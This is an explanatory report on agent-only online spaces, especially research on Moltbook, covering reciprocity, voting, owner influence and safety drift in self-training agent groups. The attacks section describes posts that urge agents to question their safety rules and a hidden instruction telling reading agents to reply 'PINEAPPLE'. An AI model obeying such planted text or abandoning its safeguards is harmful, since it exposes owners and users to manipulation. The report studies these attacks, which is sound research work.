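People have predicted meeting places for software agents before. General Magic, a company that split off from Apple in 1990, developed the programming language Telescript for such places. By 1994 it had an alliance of 16 telecommunications and electronics companies, including Sony, Motorola and AT&T. General Magic engineer Jim White described the plan in detail in *Mobile Agent White Paper* (1996).

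A Telescript agent was a program that could move to another computer while running and take its data along. The network consisted of "places" that each offered a service. White describes an electronic shopping centre with one place for theatre tickets, another for flowers and a directory for finding the rest. A resident agent in each place acted as its shopkeeper.

To buy theatre tickets, a user's agent would run an instruction called "go", which required a destination and conditions such as a deadline. On arrival, it would run "meet" and name the ticket seller's agent. If the seller's agent accepted, the two could exchange information and complete the sale on the same computer. The user's agent could also connect to the user's device to show the free seats and let the user choose. It would then travel home.

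Agents travelled because networks were slow and expensive. White gives the example of deleting old files from a distant computer. If the user's computer sends each command separately, it needs one request and one reply to get the list of files, then another request and reply for each file. That makes 2(*n* + 1) messages for *n* files, or 102 for 50 files. An agent that travels to the distant computer and does the work there needs only one message, which carries the agent.

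To keep order, White's plan required every agent and place to reveal which person or organisation it represented, so none could be anonymous. Each agent also carried a permit that limited what it could do and how much of a resource it could use, and the agent could not raise these limits itself.

AT&T built a network called PersonaLink on this technology, in which even a user's mailbox counted as a place, according to the journal Pen-Based Computing. PersonaLink was closed to the wider internet, and AT&T shut it down in 1996. General Magic's partners stopped making its handheld devices by 1997, and the company ceased operations in 2002. White had changed course well before then. He told Pen-Based Computing that the internet was "clearly the emerging electronic marketplace" because of its size, growth and amount of content.

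White correctly forecast some of the errands agents would run, such as shopping for their owners, but about 30 years later they largely do this on websites made for people, not where White expected. Connections also became fast, cheap and permanent, which removed much of the reason to send a program across the network. Today's argument for separate spaces similarly rests partly on the cost of the computing power that agents use on human web pages, which better models and cheaper computing could reduce.

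Telescript is an imperfect comparison because it needed both sides to run the same special language. Today's agents can use ordinary language over the existing internet, which makes a new meeting place much easier to start. Telescript's failure is also not evidence about whether people will be excluded, because White intended the marketplace for people as well as agents. But it does show that a sensible technical argument and the support of 16 large companies don't make an outcome certain.

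### When a path can still be changed

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops largely by its own logic and that society has to adapt. Its critics reply that people shape technology through their choices and conflicts. The political scientist Allan Dafoe argued in 2015 that both sides can be right, depending mainly on the scale of analysis. Someone who studies a single company over a few years will see many choices, but over decades and across many countries, economic and military competition tends to eliminate those who give up a large advantage, whatever their preferences.

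This helps to explain why the three claims differ in strength. The pressure to remove people depends on how much an operator loses by keeping them involved, which varies with the kind of space. If agents that deal with each other save a lot of money, a company that refuses to use them may eventually lose to one that does. A host that lets the public read its forum gives up little or nothing, so competition is unlikely to force it to stop.

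In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it is so widespread that changing it is slow and expensive. In 2026 agent-only spaces are mostly at the early stage. A host can rewrite a forum's rules in an afternoon, but there is little evidence about which rules work.

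Collingridge favored decisions that are easy to correct later. The danger is lock-in, where an early choice becomes too hard to reverse. In 1989, the economist Brian Arthur used a model to show how network effects and similar advantages of size can lead to lock-in even when everyone would have preferred something else.

Suppose owners can send their agents to either of two markets. They value the open one, where people can read the messages, at 10 points and the closed one at 6, plus one point for every 1,000 members a market already has. If the markets are the same size, every newcomer chooses the open one. But if the closed market starts early and is 5,000 members ahead, it is worth one point more than the open one, so every newcomer joins it. The gap then grows, and no single member can reverse the trend by leaving.

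Two measures could change the outcome in this example. A host or regulator could act before the gap reaches 4,000 members, the point where the advantages balance. Or the two markets could let their members trade with each other. A newcomer would then reach the same members from either market, so the closed market would lose its size advantage and the open one would win again by 4 points.

Komaitis and Chowdhury recommend this second approach, known as interoperability, for personal agents. They warn that users could become locked into one agent or platform because it has become their gateway to the internet. An agent that stores a user's passwords, preferences and past purchases becomes harder to replace each year, unless the user can move that information elsewhere.

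They also point out that separate standards for identity, permission and communication between agents are gradually forming what they call an "authority layer" for the internet. The choices made in these standards deserve early attention, because if a standard leaves out who authorised an action, thousands of companies may have to change their software to add it later. Whether people may post on a particular forum is much less urgent, because the host can change that rule at any time.

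### Whether predictions help to bring it about

A prediction can come true because people act on it. If most shops believe that customers will soon send agents, they will build storefronts for agents, which will give customers more reason to get an agent. Meta's plan for a network of agents benefits from this kind of belief because businesses are more likely to join if they expect the network to succeed. Regulators may also decide not to write rules for something they think nobody can stop.

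Dotson (2015) studies how citizens come to see certain technologies as obligatory or unavoidable, and treats this belief as an obstacle to democratic control over technology. The same could apply to agents. A town council that regards agent-only services as inevitable will discuss how to adapt to them, and may never ask whether residents should keep the right to deal with a person.

Believing a prediction is not enough to make it come true. General Magic had famous partners and a great deal of money, and investors doubled the value of its shares after it went public in 1995, but too few people bought the devices. A prediction can also lead people to prevent what it describes. Clark's picture of people lost in a room full of agents is a reason to start building translators now, and the picture will be less accurate if they work.

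There is little direct evidence of how much such talk has influenced the growth of agent-only spaces. The risk is greatest when a forecast is about a network, because the value of joining depends on what others are expected to do. It is smaller when the forecast is about a rule that one host can set alone. For example, a host that says people will inevitably be unable to read its agents' messages can still choose to let people read them.

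## What has happened in spaces left to agents

Moltbook is by far the most closely studied agent-only space. Studies broadly agree that its agents write a great deal but rarely hold a conversation, though they differ on whether the agents learn from each other.

*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) covered the nine days from 28 January to 5 February 2026, when 27,269 agents wrote 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments. A keyword search found about 100,000 mentions of governance, almost as many mentions of economic matters, and 50 communities devoted to religion. One religion, Crustafarianism, had a lobster god, five tenets and 51 subscribers.

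These counts show what agents wrote about, but not whether they built any institutions. A post that proposes a constitution counts as governance even if no other agent reads it. Records of who replied to whom are better evidence of whether institutions formed.

### Who replies to whom

Reciprocity is the share of links from one member to another that also exist in the opposite direction (Hou and Ji, 2026, *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*). On a forum, a link runs from agent A to agent B if A has commented on something B wrote. Repeated comments from A to B still make one link, and replies to oneself don't count.

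Suppose four agents have five links: A→B, B→A, A→C, A→D and C→D. Only the first two are returned, so reciprocity is 2/5, or 40%. Some researchers count connected pairs of agents instead. One of the four connected pairs here is mutual, which gives 25%. A host that compares its forum with another needs to use the same method for both.

Zhang and colleagues counted 3,083 mutual pairs and 142,899 one-way pairs, so 2.1% of pairs were mutual. Each mutual pair contains two links, so 4.1% of links (6,166 of 149,065) were returned. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) found 3.3% over the first 40 days, in a much larger collection of 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments.

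For human online communities, Zerhoudi and colleagues cite earlier research that found reciprocity of 30% to 60%, and 22% on Twitter, though the Twitter figure measures a different kind of link, who follows whom. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues, 2026) makes a fairer comparison, between Moltbook's first six months and six months of Reddit in 2008, when Reddit had just begun to let users create communities. In groups of three users, it was more common on Moltbook for one user to comment on two others and get no reply from either, while patterns with a mutual exchange were more common on Reddit. The shortage of replies on Moltbook is therefore probably not just a side effect of its chaotic launch.

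Conversations were also shallow, although the numbers depend heavily on which discussions a researcher includes. A discussion is flat if every comment answers the original post rather than another comment. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 85.6% of discussions were flat and that 91.4% of authors never commented under their own post. But a discussion with one comment is always flat, and the typical discussion had only two commenters. Garcia found that just 13.2% of discussions with at least 25 comments were flat.

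Even in those larger discussions, the longest chain of replies typically had three comments. A discussion with ten times as many comments was only about a quarter deeper. A host that wants to know whether its members converse should measure depth only in discussions above a minimum size and check how often authors come back.

### Attacks and how much attention they got

Zhang and colleagues used pattern-matching software to look for attacks and flagged 15,915. Of these, 61.5% were what they call API injection, roughly commands aimed at a programming interface. Another 31.9% were social engineering, in which an attacker persuades the target instead of exploiting a technical flaw, and only 3.7% were prompt injection.

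One social engineering post, "Awakening Code: Breaking Free from Human Chains", used the language of liberation to urge agents to question their safety rules. A more technical post contained hidden instructions telling any agent that read them to reply with the word "PINEAPPLE" and its username, which would show the attacker which agents obey such instructions.

The paper concludes that social engineering "far outperforms" prompt injection, but its percentages are shares of the attempts that the software recognised, not success rates. The categories are also loose, since the paper's main example of prompt injection is a post with code for exploiting a flaw in Moltbook's voting system.

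The replies give slightly more evidence of whether the attacks worked. About 17% of responses to attack posts treated the attack as an interesting philosophical idea, 7.5% warned against it or reported it, and 4.9% went along with it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training agents to be thoughtful conversation partners may also make them easier to manipulate. However, an agent can agree with a post and then do nothing, or ignore it publicly and follow its instructions on the owner's computer, and a forum's records do not show which happened.

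In the paper's data, attack posts had an average score (upvotes minus downvotes) of 309.3, about six times the average of 51.3 for other posts.

This figure is probably misleading. The highest-scoring post had 730,718 points, or almost 27 for every agent in the study. The paper's averages imply about 5,600 attack posts, so one post with that score would raise their average by 130 points, and two would account for the whole difference. The vote counts are also doubtful, because the flaw in the voting system apparently let an agent send 50 votes at once. In the later data of Zerhoudi and colleagues, no post has more than 7,858 upvotes.

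Attack posts also received about twice as many comments, an average of 8.0 against 3.8. That gap is smaller but harder to dismiss, though automated accounts can inflate comment counts too. A host could measure responses more reliably by counting how many different agents replied to each post, treating accounts with the same owner as one.

Some agents gave away information without any obvious attacker. Zhang and colleagues found 572 strings that looked like API keys, the secret codes that let a program use an online service, in text from 101 agents. A stranger could use a working key at the owner's expense, but the researchers could not confirm how many worked. Very few accounts produced many of the 25,376 possible leaks in the wider set, and one agent produced about a third of the set.

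### What resembles a human forum

The longest record, by Garcia, Giordano De Marzo and Andres Marin, follows Moltbook until 6 October 2026. About 124,000 agents posted or commented in the busiest week, during the launch, and the weekly number later fell to less than a tenth of that. By October the forum still received roughly 10,000 posts a day, but only a few dozen new agents became active each day.

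Attention on Moltbook resembles attention among people in several ways. Most posts get few comments or none, while a handful get thousands. Interest in a post also fades in a similar way, which a host can measure by the percentage growth in its comments each half hour. Earlier research found that on Twitter, a post ten times as old grows about a tenth as fast. On Moltbook, it grows about a seventeenth as fast.

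Moltbook differs most clearly from Reddit in voting. On Reddit, a discussion with ten times as many comments tends to have about ten times as many upvotes, but on Moltbook it has only about six times as many. Garcia tested several explanations, including that large discussions attract more downvotes, that votes stop arriving before comments do, and that agents vote for well-known authors. None accounted for the gap, and its cause remains unknown.

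The similarities are weaker evidence of human-like behaviour than they may seem. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026), a study of the first three and a half days, points out that very unequal participation and short paths between members can arise in many kinds of network. For example, if a forum shows popular posts to more members, those posts will become even more popular whether the members are people or simple programs. The shallow conversations and low reciprocity are more distinctive.

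Spam also affects these results. Garcia identified and excluded 33,578 posts that automated accounts had flooded with repetitive comments. These were less than 1% of all posts but held about half of the stored comments, so anyone who included them when measuring the average discussion would mostly be describing spam.

Emotions do not seem to spread easily. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha, 2026) examined almost 2.9 million posts and found that negative ones received many more replies than neutral or positive ones. But those replies were mostly neutral, and there was little sign that a bad mood carried over from one day to the next.

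### A few winners and many short lives

Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the top 1% of agents on Moltbook received 43.5% of all upvotes on posts. A host can calculate this share by ranking agents by the upvotes their posts received, then dividing the top 1%'s upvotes by the total.

Researchers often summarise the whole distribution with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one member of a large group has everything. It is the sum of the differences between every two members, divided by the number of members times the group's total. If four agents have 0, 0, 2 and 8 upvotes, the six differences add up to 26, and the Gini coefficient is 26/(4 × 10) = 0.65. For upvotes per agent on Moltbook, Zerhoudi and colleagues give 0.901 in one place and 0.931 in another, and either value means that upvotes were distributed extremely unequally.

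Agents on Moltbook could gain high status without posting much. Each agent has a score called karma, which is supposed to reflect the votes it has received. The agent with the most karma, about 235,000, had written only four posts. Posts received only 0.6% as many downvotes as upvotes. Since 97.3% of comments had no upvotes, a new member could learn little from the scores about which comments were good.

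A few agents also did much of the writing. In Zhang and colleagues' nine-day dataset, the ten most active agents wrote almost half of all comments. The busiest, WinWard, wrote 31,740 comments and 79 posts. More than half of all comments were exact copies of other comments, and one text appeared over 10,000 times. A large comment total can therefore come from a few agents posting the same text repeatedly.

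Zhang and colleagues found that nearly half of the communities died within an hour of their creation, and that the median lifespan among those with at least one post was 1.8 hours. The nine-day observation period makes lifespans look shorter, because a community that opened on the eighth day could not have been recorded as lasting a week. A host could avoid this problem by waiting 30 days after each community opens and then checking whether at least two agents with different owners still post there.

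Individual agents did not stay long either. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 92.7% of agents that had posted or commented at least five times had stopped by the end of the 40 days. They counted an agent as stopped if it had been silent for the last two days, which could include agents that still visited weekly. But the six-month data of Di Ciocco and colleagues show a similar pattern. Tens of thousands of agents had less than two weeks between their first and last post, and only hundreds had three months or more. These periods were spread much more evenly among Reddit's users in 2008. The short observation period explains little of the difference, because most of Moltbook's agents arrived early enough to become long-standing members.

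### Do agents learn from each other?

People who join a group usually pick up its habits and repeat what earns approval. Two studies of Moltbook reached nearly opposite conclusions about whether agents do the same.

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, used 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments from the launch to 8 February. To track whether an agent's subjects changed, they turned each post into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The distance between two embeddings is close to 0 when the texts mean nearly the same thing.

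To test the effect of votes, they took ten consecutive posts by an agent and picked out the three with the highest scores and the three with the lowest. They then checked whether the agent's next ten posts moved towards the first group and away from the second. Suppose the first ten posts are on average 0.30 away from both groups. If the next ten are 0.25 away from the high-scoring group and 0.34 away from the low-scoring one, the agent has moved 0.05 closer to the first and 0.04 further from the second, for a total of 0.09. The total should be around zero for an agent that ignores votes.

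The agents scored around zero. Their results were almost the same when the researchers shuffled the votes at random among the posts, as one would expect if votes made no difference. A second test compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on someone else's post with the 20 it wrote afterwards. The later posts were no more similar to the one it had commented on.

Li, Li and Zhou also found no lasting leaders. Each day they calculated which agents received the most attention, giving extra weight to attention from prominent agents. A few agents stood out each day, but they were not the same ones. This is compatible with the very unequal votes, because different agents can receive most of the votes on different days. They then published 45 posts asking agents to name influential members or notable posts. Only 15 got any comments, and only one got valid recommendations, which did not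 agree with each other.

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, studied 148,335 agents over a longer period, from 27 January to 28 February, and concluded that agents respond strongly to rewards. For each agent, they calculated the share of its posts that came after its most upvoted one. They interpret a share above 50% as a sign that the reward led the agent to post more. The share averaged about 60% among agents with the most karma and about 35% among those with little.

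That benchmark works poorly for agents with few posts. If an agent writes three posts and any of them is equally likely to be the most popular, on average one post follows it, which is 33% of the total. With 100 posts, the expected share is almost 50%. Agents with little karma probably tend to have fewer posts, so part of the difference between 60% and 35% could appear even if no agent noticed its votes. The measure also depends on timing. An agent that posts at a steady rate for a month and writes its most popular post in the first week will write most of its posts afterwards.

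Feng and colleagues also compared each agent's posts with its description of itself. Of the 9,214 agents they tested, 71% wrote posts that matched their description less well after their most popular post than before it. The average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256. But the researchers also found that agents drift away from their descriptions in their first week anyway, so votes may not explain all of the decline.

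Posts that create cryptocurrency tokens make the result even harder to interpret. Each is a line of code in a fixed format, and together they make up 57.2% of the posts in the *MoltNet* data. Agents published more than 356,000 of them on 9 February alone. If an agent that described itself as a poet had a popular poem in early February and then joined the token craze, the poem's success would seem to have caused the change. Feng and colleagues do not mention removing token posts from their tests of rewards. Li, Li and Zhou used data that end one day before the peak in token posts, and they also removed posts that agents had repeated more than 1,000 times.

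The evidence on norms is more convincing, although it supports a modest claim. Feng and colleagues grouped similar posts in 189 communities and had a language model judge whether each group followed a recognisable convention. At least one clear convention appeared in 130 of the communities. To check the model, they compared its judgments on the token posts with the results of a simple program that detects those posts' fixed format, and the two agreed almost perfectly.

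A shared format only becomes a norm, in the sense used here, if members enforce it. To look for enforcement, the researchers examined 160 communities unrelated to tokens. They found 886 posts that discussed the token flood, of which 305 were complaints, such as that a feed was almost entirely code. Some complaints came from communities that the flood had never reached. These posts show that agents can object to behaviour that spoils a forum, but not that the objections had any effect. Complaints were also rare, at about one for every 2,000 token posts.

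The two studies directly conflict only on rewards. Li, Li and Zhou have the stronger test on that question because they checked their result against shuffled votes, but their test could still miss a real effect. More than half of Moltbook's posts receive no upvotes, so many agents' "successful" and "unsuccessful" posts may have had nearly the same score. The test also covers less than two weeks and includes only agents that posted at least 20 times in that period.

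The other findings can be true together. An agent can move away from its own description without moving towards what is popular. It can also complain about spam because it learned in training what people dislike about spam, not because it learned anything from the community.

Conventions can form even among agents that retain nothing they learn. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, studied thousands of agents that began using a small public wiki in June 2026 to help one another pass a timed test. Each agent existed for about an hour and remembered nothing afterwards, yet individual pages developed their own consistent styles. A simple model in which each agent copies what it can see on the page reproduced most of this pattern. Similarly, an agent on Moltbook that reads a few recent posts before writing could follow the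 local format without carrying the habit into its next visit.

A longer study of Moltbook, *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026), also suggests that communities can become distinctive without changing their members. It used 100 days of data, up to 6 May, and focused on 42 busy communities. The communities' vocabularies grew about a third further apart on the study's measure, but agents that had been active for at least ten weeks did not become more alike.

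New agents mostly chose communities that already suited them. Their first posts had an average similarity of 0.47 to the community they chose, compared with 0.34 to a random other community. Agents that fitted in also stayed slightly longer, by about two days. The choice may come from the owner, since an agent told to write about cybersecurity will naturally post in a cybersecurity community.

Di Ciocco and colleagues seem to contradict this. They found that communities became less distinct and that their content drifted away from their names. However, they measured the meaning of post titles instead of vocabulary, included many smaller communities, and covered the period up to the end of July, when much of the loss occurred. Busy specialist communities may well have become more distinct in the spring while the forum as a whole became more uniform by summer. Nobody has yet applied both methods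 to the same communities and months.

### What the data cannot show

The best-known results come from a very unusual period. The attack figures cover nine days, the test of whether votes change an agent's behaviour covers less than two weeks, and the *MoltNet* results cover about a month, all during or just after a burst of publicity. The three studies that continue into May, July and October show that one-way communication, short memberships and unusual voting lasted beyond the launch, but they do not repeat the attack counts or the tests of votes.

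Some early patterns changed. Garcia found that the distribution of comments across posts closely followed a simple mathematical law at launch, but not over the full eight months. The later record is less complete because the researchers' software captured only about 85% of new posts from June on.

The agents on Moltbook in February ran on language models from early 2026. A newer model with a better memory might return to its discussions more often or recognise manipulative posts more easily. Later Moltbook data alone cannot show whether newer models have these effects, because public profiles do not list which model an agent uses. If reciprocity rose between March and October, the cause could be better models or the departure of the least sociable agents.

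Authorship is also uncertain, because public records do not reliably show how much an owner directed a post or which accounts share an owner. Zhang and colleagues found signs of coordination, such as identical posts or numbered names, in 13.7% of agents. In one case, the same token message appeared 2,411 times under 136 names. This can distort measures such as a forum's reciprocity, which falls when a spammer comments on thousands of strangers and rises when one owner's two agents reply to each other.

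Evidence from other spaces is scarce, and the records of markets and work channels are usually private. The agents that happened to find the public wiki had a common task there, which may explain why they helped each other more than agents on Moltbook seem to. Markets and work channels give their members clearer goals than a forum does, so low reciprocity on Moltbook is a poor guide to how two agents would behave if each needed an answer from the other to complete a sale.

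## Deciding what part people play

A host that bars people from posting still has to decide what else they may do. People can watch a space, set goals for their agents, remove spam or settle disputes without posting. A host can combine these roles, which take different amounts of time and let people catch different mistakes.

| Role | When people act | Cost in time and speed | What they can correct |
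|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Never | None | Nothing, until harm shows up elsewhere |
| Spectator | Afterwards | Reading time, but no delay for agents | Nothing directly, though they can warn owners, the host or the press |
| Owner who sets goals | Before the agent starts, or when it asks | Minutes for an instruction, often hours for an approval | Their own agent |
| Moderator | Before or soon after a post appears | Grows with the amount they check | Spam, attacks and broken rules |
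| Arbiter of disputes | After a complaint | High per case, but most exchanges need none | A wrong that one side notices and reports |
| Fellow member | During the conversation | Slows the agents if they wait for replies | Wrong facts, stuck work and narrow ideas |

An arbiter can only fix problems that somebody reports. If two landlords' agents agree to raise rents, neither landlord will object, and the tenants may never hear of the agreement. A moderator who checks messages without waiting for a report could find it.

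Moderators can save time by judging accounts instead of posts. On 5 February 2026, four Moltbook accounts that seem to have worked together wrote more than 118,000 comments, according to Li. Reading those comments at ten seconds each would take about 328 hours, but a list of the day's most active accounts would include all four. Their share of comments later fell from 32.1% to 0.5%, and Li attributes the drop to action by the host.

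### What it costs to wait for people

In June 2026, 239 personal agents served the participants of Edge Esmeralda, a month-long gathering in Northern California. The agents looked for people their owners might want to meet and negotiated with each other before suggesting an introduction. Successful negotiations took a median of 4.9 seconds, according to Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened*. The median time from finding a match to both people saying yes was 20 hours.

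The human step therefore took almost 15,000 times as long as the agents' negotiation. Most of that time was probably waiting, because people sleep and check their messages when it suits them. A day's delay hardly matters for an introduction, but it would ruin a trade in goods whose price changes every minute. The human step also changed the outcome. Only 147 of the 572 introductions that agents proposed to people led to a conversation.

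Owners can avoid much of the wait by setting rules in advance. About 20 participants wrote policies for how their agents should negotiate, although the organisers had not suggested it. A rule such as "never give out my phone number" takes a minute to write, but it helps only in situations the owner has foreseen.

The participants also let AI personas representing them divide $10,000 of community funds, in ten rounds, among proposals such as a sauna and a medical imaging study. The decisions became final without the participants' confirmation. One participant said their persona had voted "pretty much how I would have", while another corrected a vote. Two comments are too few to show how often the personas were wrong. Asking participants to confirm the decisions might have added 20 hours per round, or a little more than eight days in total, which a month-long event could probably have absorbed.

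Another option is to require approval only for certain actions. AI Village is a charity's project in which more than 15 agents share a group chat and usually get a new goal each week. Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works* that staff typically send one to four steering messages during the agents' 20-hour week. But an agent must ask for permission before it contacts a person who has not written to it first. Staff introduced this rule because the agents often overestimated how much their messages would help the recipients, or did not consider it at all. The agents can still contact other AI systems freely, so they wait for approval only when they might waste a stranger's time.

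### How much people steered Moltbook

Moltbook's rules keep people from posting, but owners had a lot of influence on what appeared there. Li estimates that influence from the timing of posts, since an owner's orders tend to disturb the even gaps between posts made on a timer. Li measures the unevenness with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps (how widely they spread) divided by their average.

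Suppose one agent leaves gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours between five posts, and another leaves gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours. Both average four hours, but the coefficient of variation is about 0.18 for the first agent and 1.44 for the second. Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous, those above 1.0 as human-influenced, and the rest as unclear.

Li's data cover 55,932 agents over Moltbook's first two weeks, but 82% of them had posted too little to classify. Of the 9,838 that had posted at least five times, 15.3% were autonomous by this method, 54.8% were human-influenced and 29.9% were unclear.

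The method probably misses many autonomous agents, because an agent doesn't have to post every time it wakes. If it wakes every four hours and posts on a random half of its visits, its coefficient will be about 0.71 over a long period, which Li would class as unclear. To count as autonomous, it would have to post on more than three-quarters of its visits. Random skipping doesn't explain coefficients above 1.0, but these can have causes other than an owner's orders, such as a laptop that stays off all weekend.

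Li's main check on the method uses an outage that followed a security breach. Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours and reset every agent's key, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This makes sense if the owners who step in often were the first to notice the site was back.

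However, the 36.9% is close to the overall share in an earlier, smaller dataset. The overall share in the final data is 54.8%, so the real contrast may be weaker. Li also says, in a conflicting account, that timer-driven agents resumed first because they did not need reconnecting. That cannot be right if the reset affected every agent.

Li also checked timing against the type of owner and the content of posts. In an earlier version of the study, 28.5% of the most irregular agents belonged to X accounts with no followers, compared with 18.3% of the most regular ones, and irregular agents wrote more promotional posts. In the larger dataset, neither the type of owner nor the content had a clear connection to timing.

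Separate evidence of human involvement comes from Zhang and colleagues, who found that activity on Moltbook rose and fell over the day in line with owners' time zones. Timers that run around the clock would not produce this pattern, although computers that owners switch off at night could. Owners clearly played a large part, but Li's exact percentages are uncertain.

Li also looked for the first agent to post about each of six themes that drew public attention, including AI consciousness, the lobster religion Crustafarianism and hostility towards humans. None was clearly autonomous. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Li could classify only four of the six by their timing. If 15.3% of agents are autonomous, four chosen at random would include none about half the time.

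The restart is a better clue, because anti-human posts fell from 0.43% of all posts before the breach to 0.06% afterwards. This drop would be expected if the posts depended on owners who did not reconnect, but the novelty may also have worn off.

A host can also shape what agents discuss without posting anything. Many agents wrote about "my human", a phrase that appears in Moltbook's instruction file. Posts that followed the file's suggestions averaged 38 upvotes, compared with 8 for other posts.

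An owner may have less influence on the replies than on the opening post. In discussions that human-influenced agents started, opening posts averaged 119 words and replies two levels down averaged 16. In those that autonomous agents started, the averages were 67 and 38. Li interprets the steeper fall as human influence fading, but length is a crude measure of influence, and the opening post can still shape a short reply.

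### The argument for outside input

Human steering is a nuisance to a researcher who wants to see what agents do alone. But *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents need outside input to stay safe. It claims that agents cannot remain as safe as they were at the start if they keep learning in a closed loop, where they learn only from what the group itself produces and receive nothing from people.

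The argument begins with an imaginary standard, called the reference distribution. It gives every possible text the probability it should have under human standards of safety. Nobody can write this distribution down, but an agent also produces each text with some probability, so in principle one can compare the two. Wang and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ π(z) log [π(z) / P(z)]

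Here π(z) is the reference probability of a text z, and P(z) is the probability that the agents produce it. The divergence is zero if the two distributions match, and it grows as the agents become less likely to produce texts that have a high reference probability.

Suppose an agent can only refuse a dangerous request or help with it, and the reference refusal rate is 99%. Using natural logarithms, the divergence is 0 if the agent also refuses 99% of the time, about 0.07 if it refuses 90% of the time, and about 0.64 if it refuses 50% of the time.

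A group meets the isolation condition if its next state depends only on its present state, with no new information about the reference. In each round, the agents write texts, may filter them by their own criteria, and train on what is left. If a person corrects the texts according to human standards, the group is no longer isolated.

Wang and colleagues apply the data processing inequality to an isolated group. This is the basic result in information theory that processing data cannot add information about where the data came from. For example, photocopying a letter will not restore an illegible word. In the same way, the agents' information about the reference can stay the same or fall with each round, but it cannot rise.

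Rare behaviour is especially likely to be missed because agents train on a limited number of samples. If a behaviour has probability *p*, the chance that it is missing from *N* independent samples is (1 − *p*)^*N*. If *p* is 1/1,000 and there are 1,000 samples, this is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. If *p* stays the same over five such rounds, the chance that the behaviour is missing from at least one of them is about 90%.

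This could affect safety because some important behaviour is rare. An agent may seldom be asked to help make a poison, so a round of training may contain no examples of it refusing. That round then does nothing directly to preserve that behaviour.

Wang and colleagues also tested two systems that used Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, running each for 20 rounds. In the first, one agent wrote questions, another learned by answering them, and the results were used to improve the questioner. In the second, agents discussed a topic and stored summaries in memory.

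The researchers tested whether a standard attack could get the agents to carry out 50 harmful requests. The question-and-answer system's harm score rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a scale from 1 (no harm) to 5 (extreme harm). Its accuracy also fell on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that test whether models repeat common falsehoods. The memory system became harmful more slowly, but its truthfulness fell more steeply.

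### Where the argument falls short

The data processing inequality does not show that safety must decline, because it allows information about the reference to stay the same. An isolated group that copied itself perfectly would lose none. Losing information also doesn't necessarily make behaviour worse.

To derive a decline, Wang and colleagues add the assumption that when a behaviour and everything similar to it are missing from a round of training, the behaviour becomes less likely by at least a certain fraction, apart from a small error term. If that fraction is 10% and the error is negligible, ten such rounds in a row reduce the behaviour's probability to about 35% of its original value or lower.

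The assumption is plausible, but much depends on what counts as similar. Practice at refusing to help with explosives might preserve an agent's refusal to help with poisons, even over many rounds in which nobody mentions poison. According to the paper's subtitle, safety is "always vanishing", but the formal conclusion is that isolated groups "typically" decline.

Another option, suggested by Wang and colleagues, is to compare the agents regularly with the original model and return to a saved version if they drift too far. This needs no new information from people, because the saved version contains everything the agents knew about the reference at the start. But it would limit what the agents can learn and would preserve any faults in the original.

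The experiments are also limited. A starting score of 3.6 out of 5 means the attack already produced fairly harmful answers, so the agents were hardly safe to begin with. They also compared the two closed systems with each other, not with a similar system that received human corrections, so further training could have weakened the model's safeguards even with human input.

In *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) trained a larger Qwen model on about 232,000 Moltbook posts, and its accuracy on one version of TruthfulQA fell from 36.6% to 18.7%. Training on the same amount of human text from Reddit instead lowered accuracy almost as much, to 21.4%. With lighter training, the Reddit text did slightly more damage than the Moltbook posts. Text from people is therefore not enough to keep a model truthful, and a person who corrects errors contributes something that an ordinary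 forum post does not.

Moltbook is a poor example of a closed loop, though Wang and colleagues treat it as one. They cite Crustafarianism as a case of agents talking each other into a false belief, but Li found that the agent that founded the religion posted at irregular intervals. Wang and colleagues also cite a rebellious post by WinWard, one of the four accounts in the comment flood. People may well have been behind both the religion and the post.

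Posting on Moltbook also does not retrain the models. An agent can save what it reads in its memory, so other agents could influence it, but Li and colleagues found little sign that they do. The posts could still affect future models if developers collect them as training data. Developers can filter that data first, so this loop is much slower and less direct than the one in the theory.

The case for outside input is strongest where agents train on each other's work. The host could have people review some of it, but reviewers can miss rare cases too. If one text in 1,000 is harmful, a person who reads 1,000 random texts has a 37% chance of seeing none of the harmful ones. Cutting that chance to 5% would take about 3,000 texts, or 25 hours of reading at 30 seconds each. Wang and colleagues also propose automatic filters, which are faster but can miss problems their rules don't cover. A host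 could use filters to pick out suspicious texts for people to read, and add a random sample to look for problems the filters miss.

### Do human members improve the results?

Most experiments with mixed groups of people and agents measure creativity or the quality of discussion, not safety. In *AI-human hybrid conversations* (Chakraborty, You and Banerjee, 2026), 221 students took part in nine online discussions over four days. In discussions without agents, 63% of participants received no reply, compared with 27% in discussions with ordinary agents and 21% in those where each agent played a persona.

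Some of that improvement is automatic, because an agent that replies to everyone leaves nobody without a reply. But the average similarity in meaning between the students' own posts also fell, from 0.40 to about 0.30, so the students raised a wider range of ideas when agents took part.

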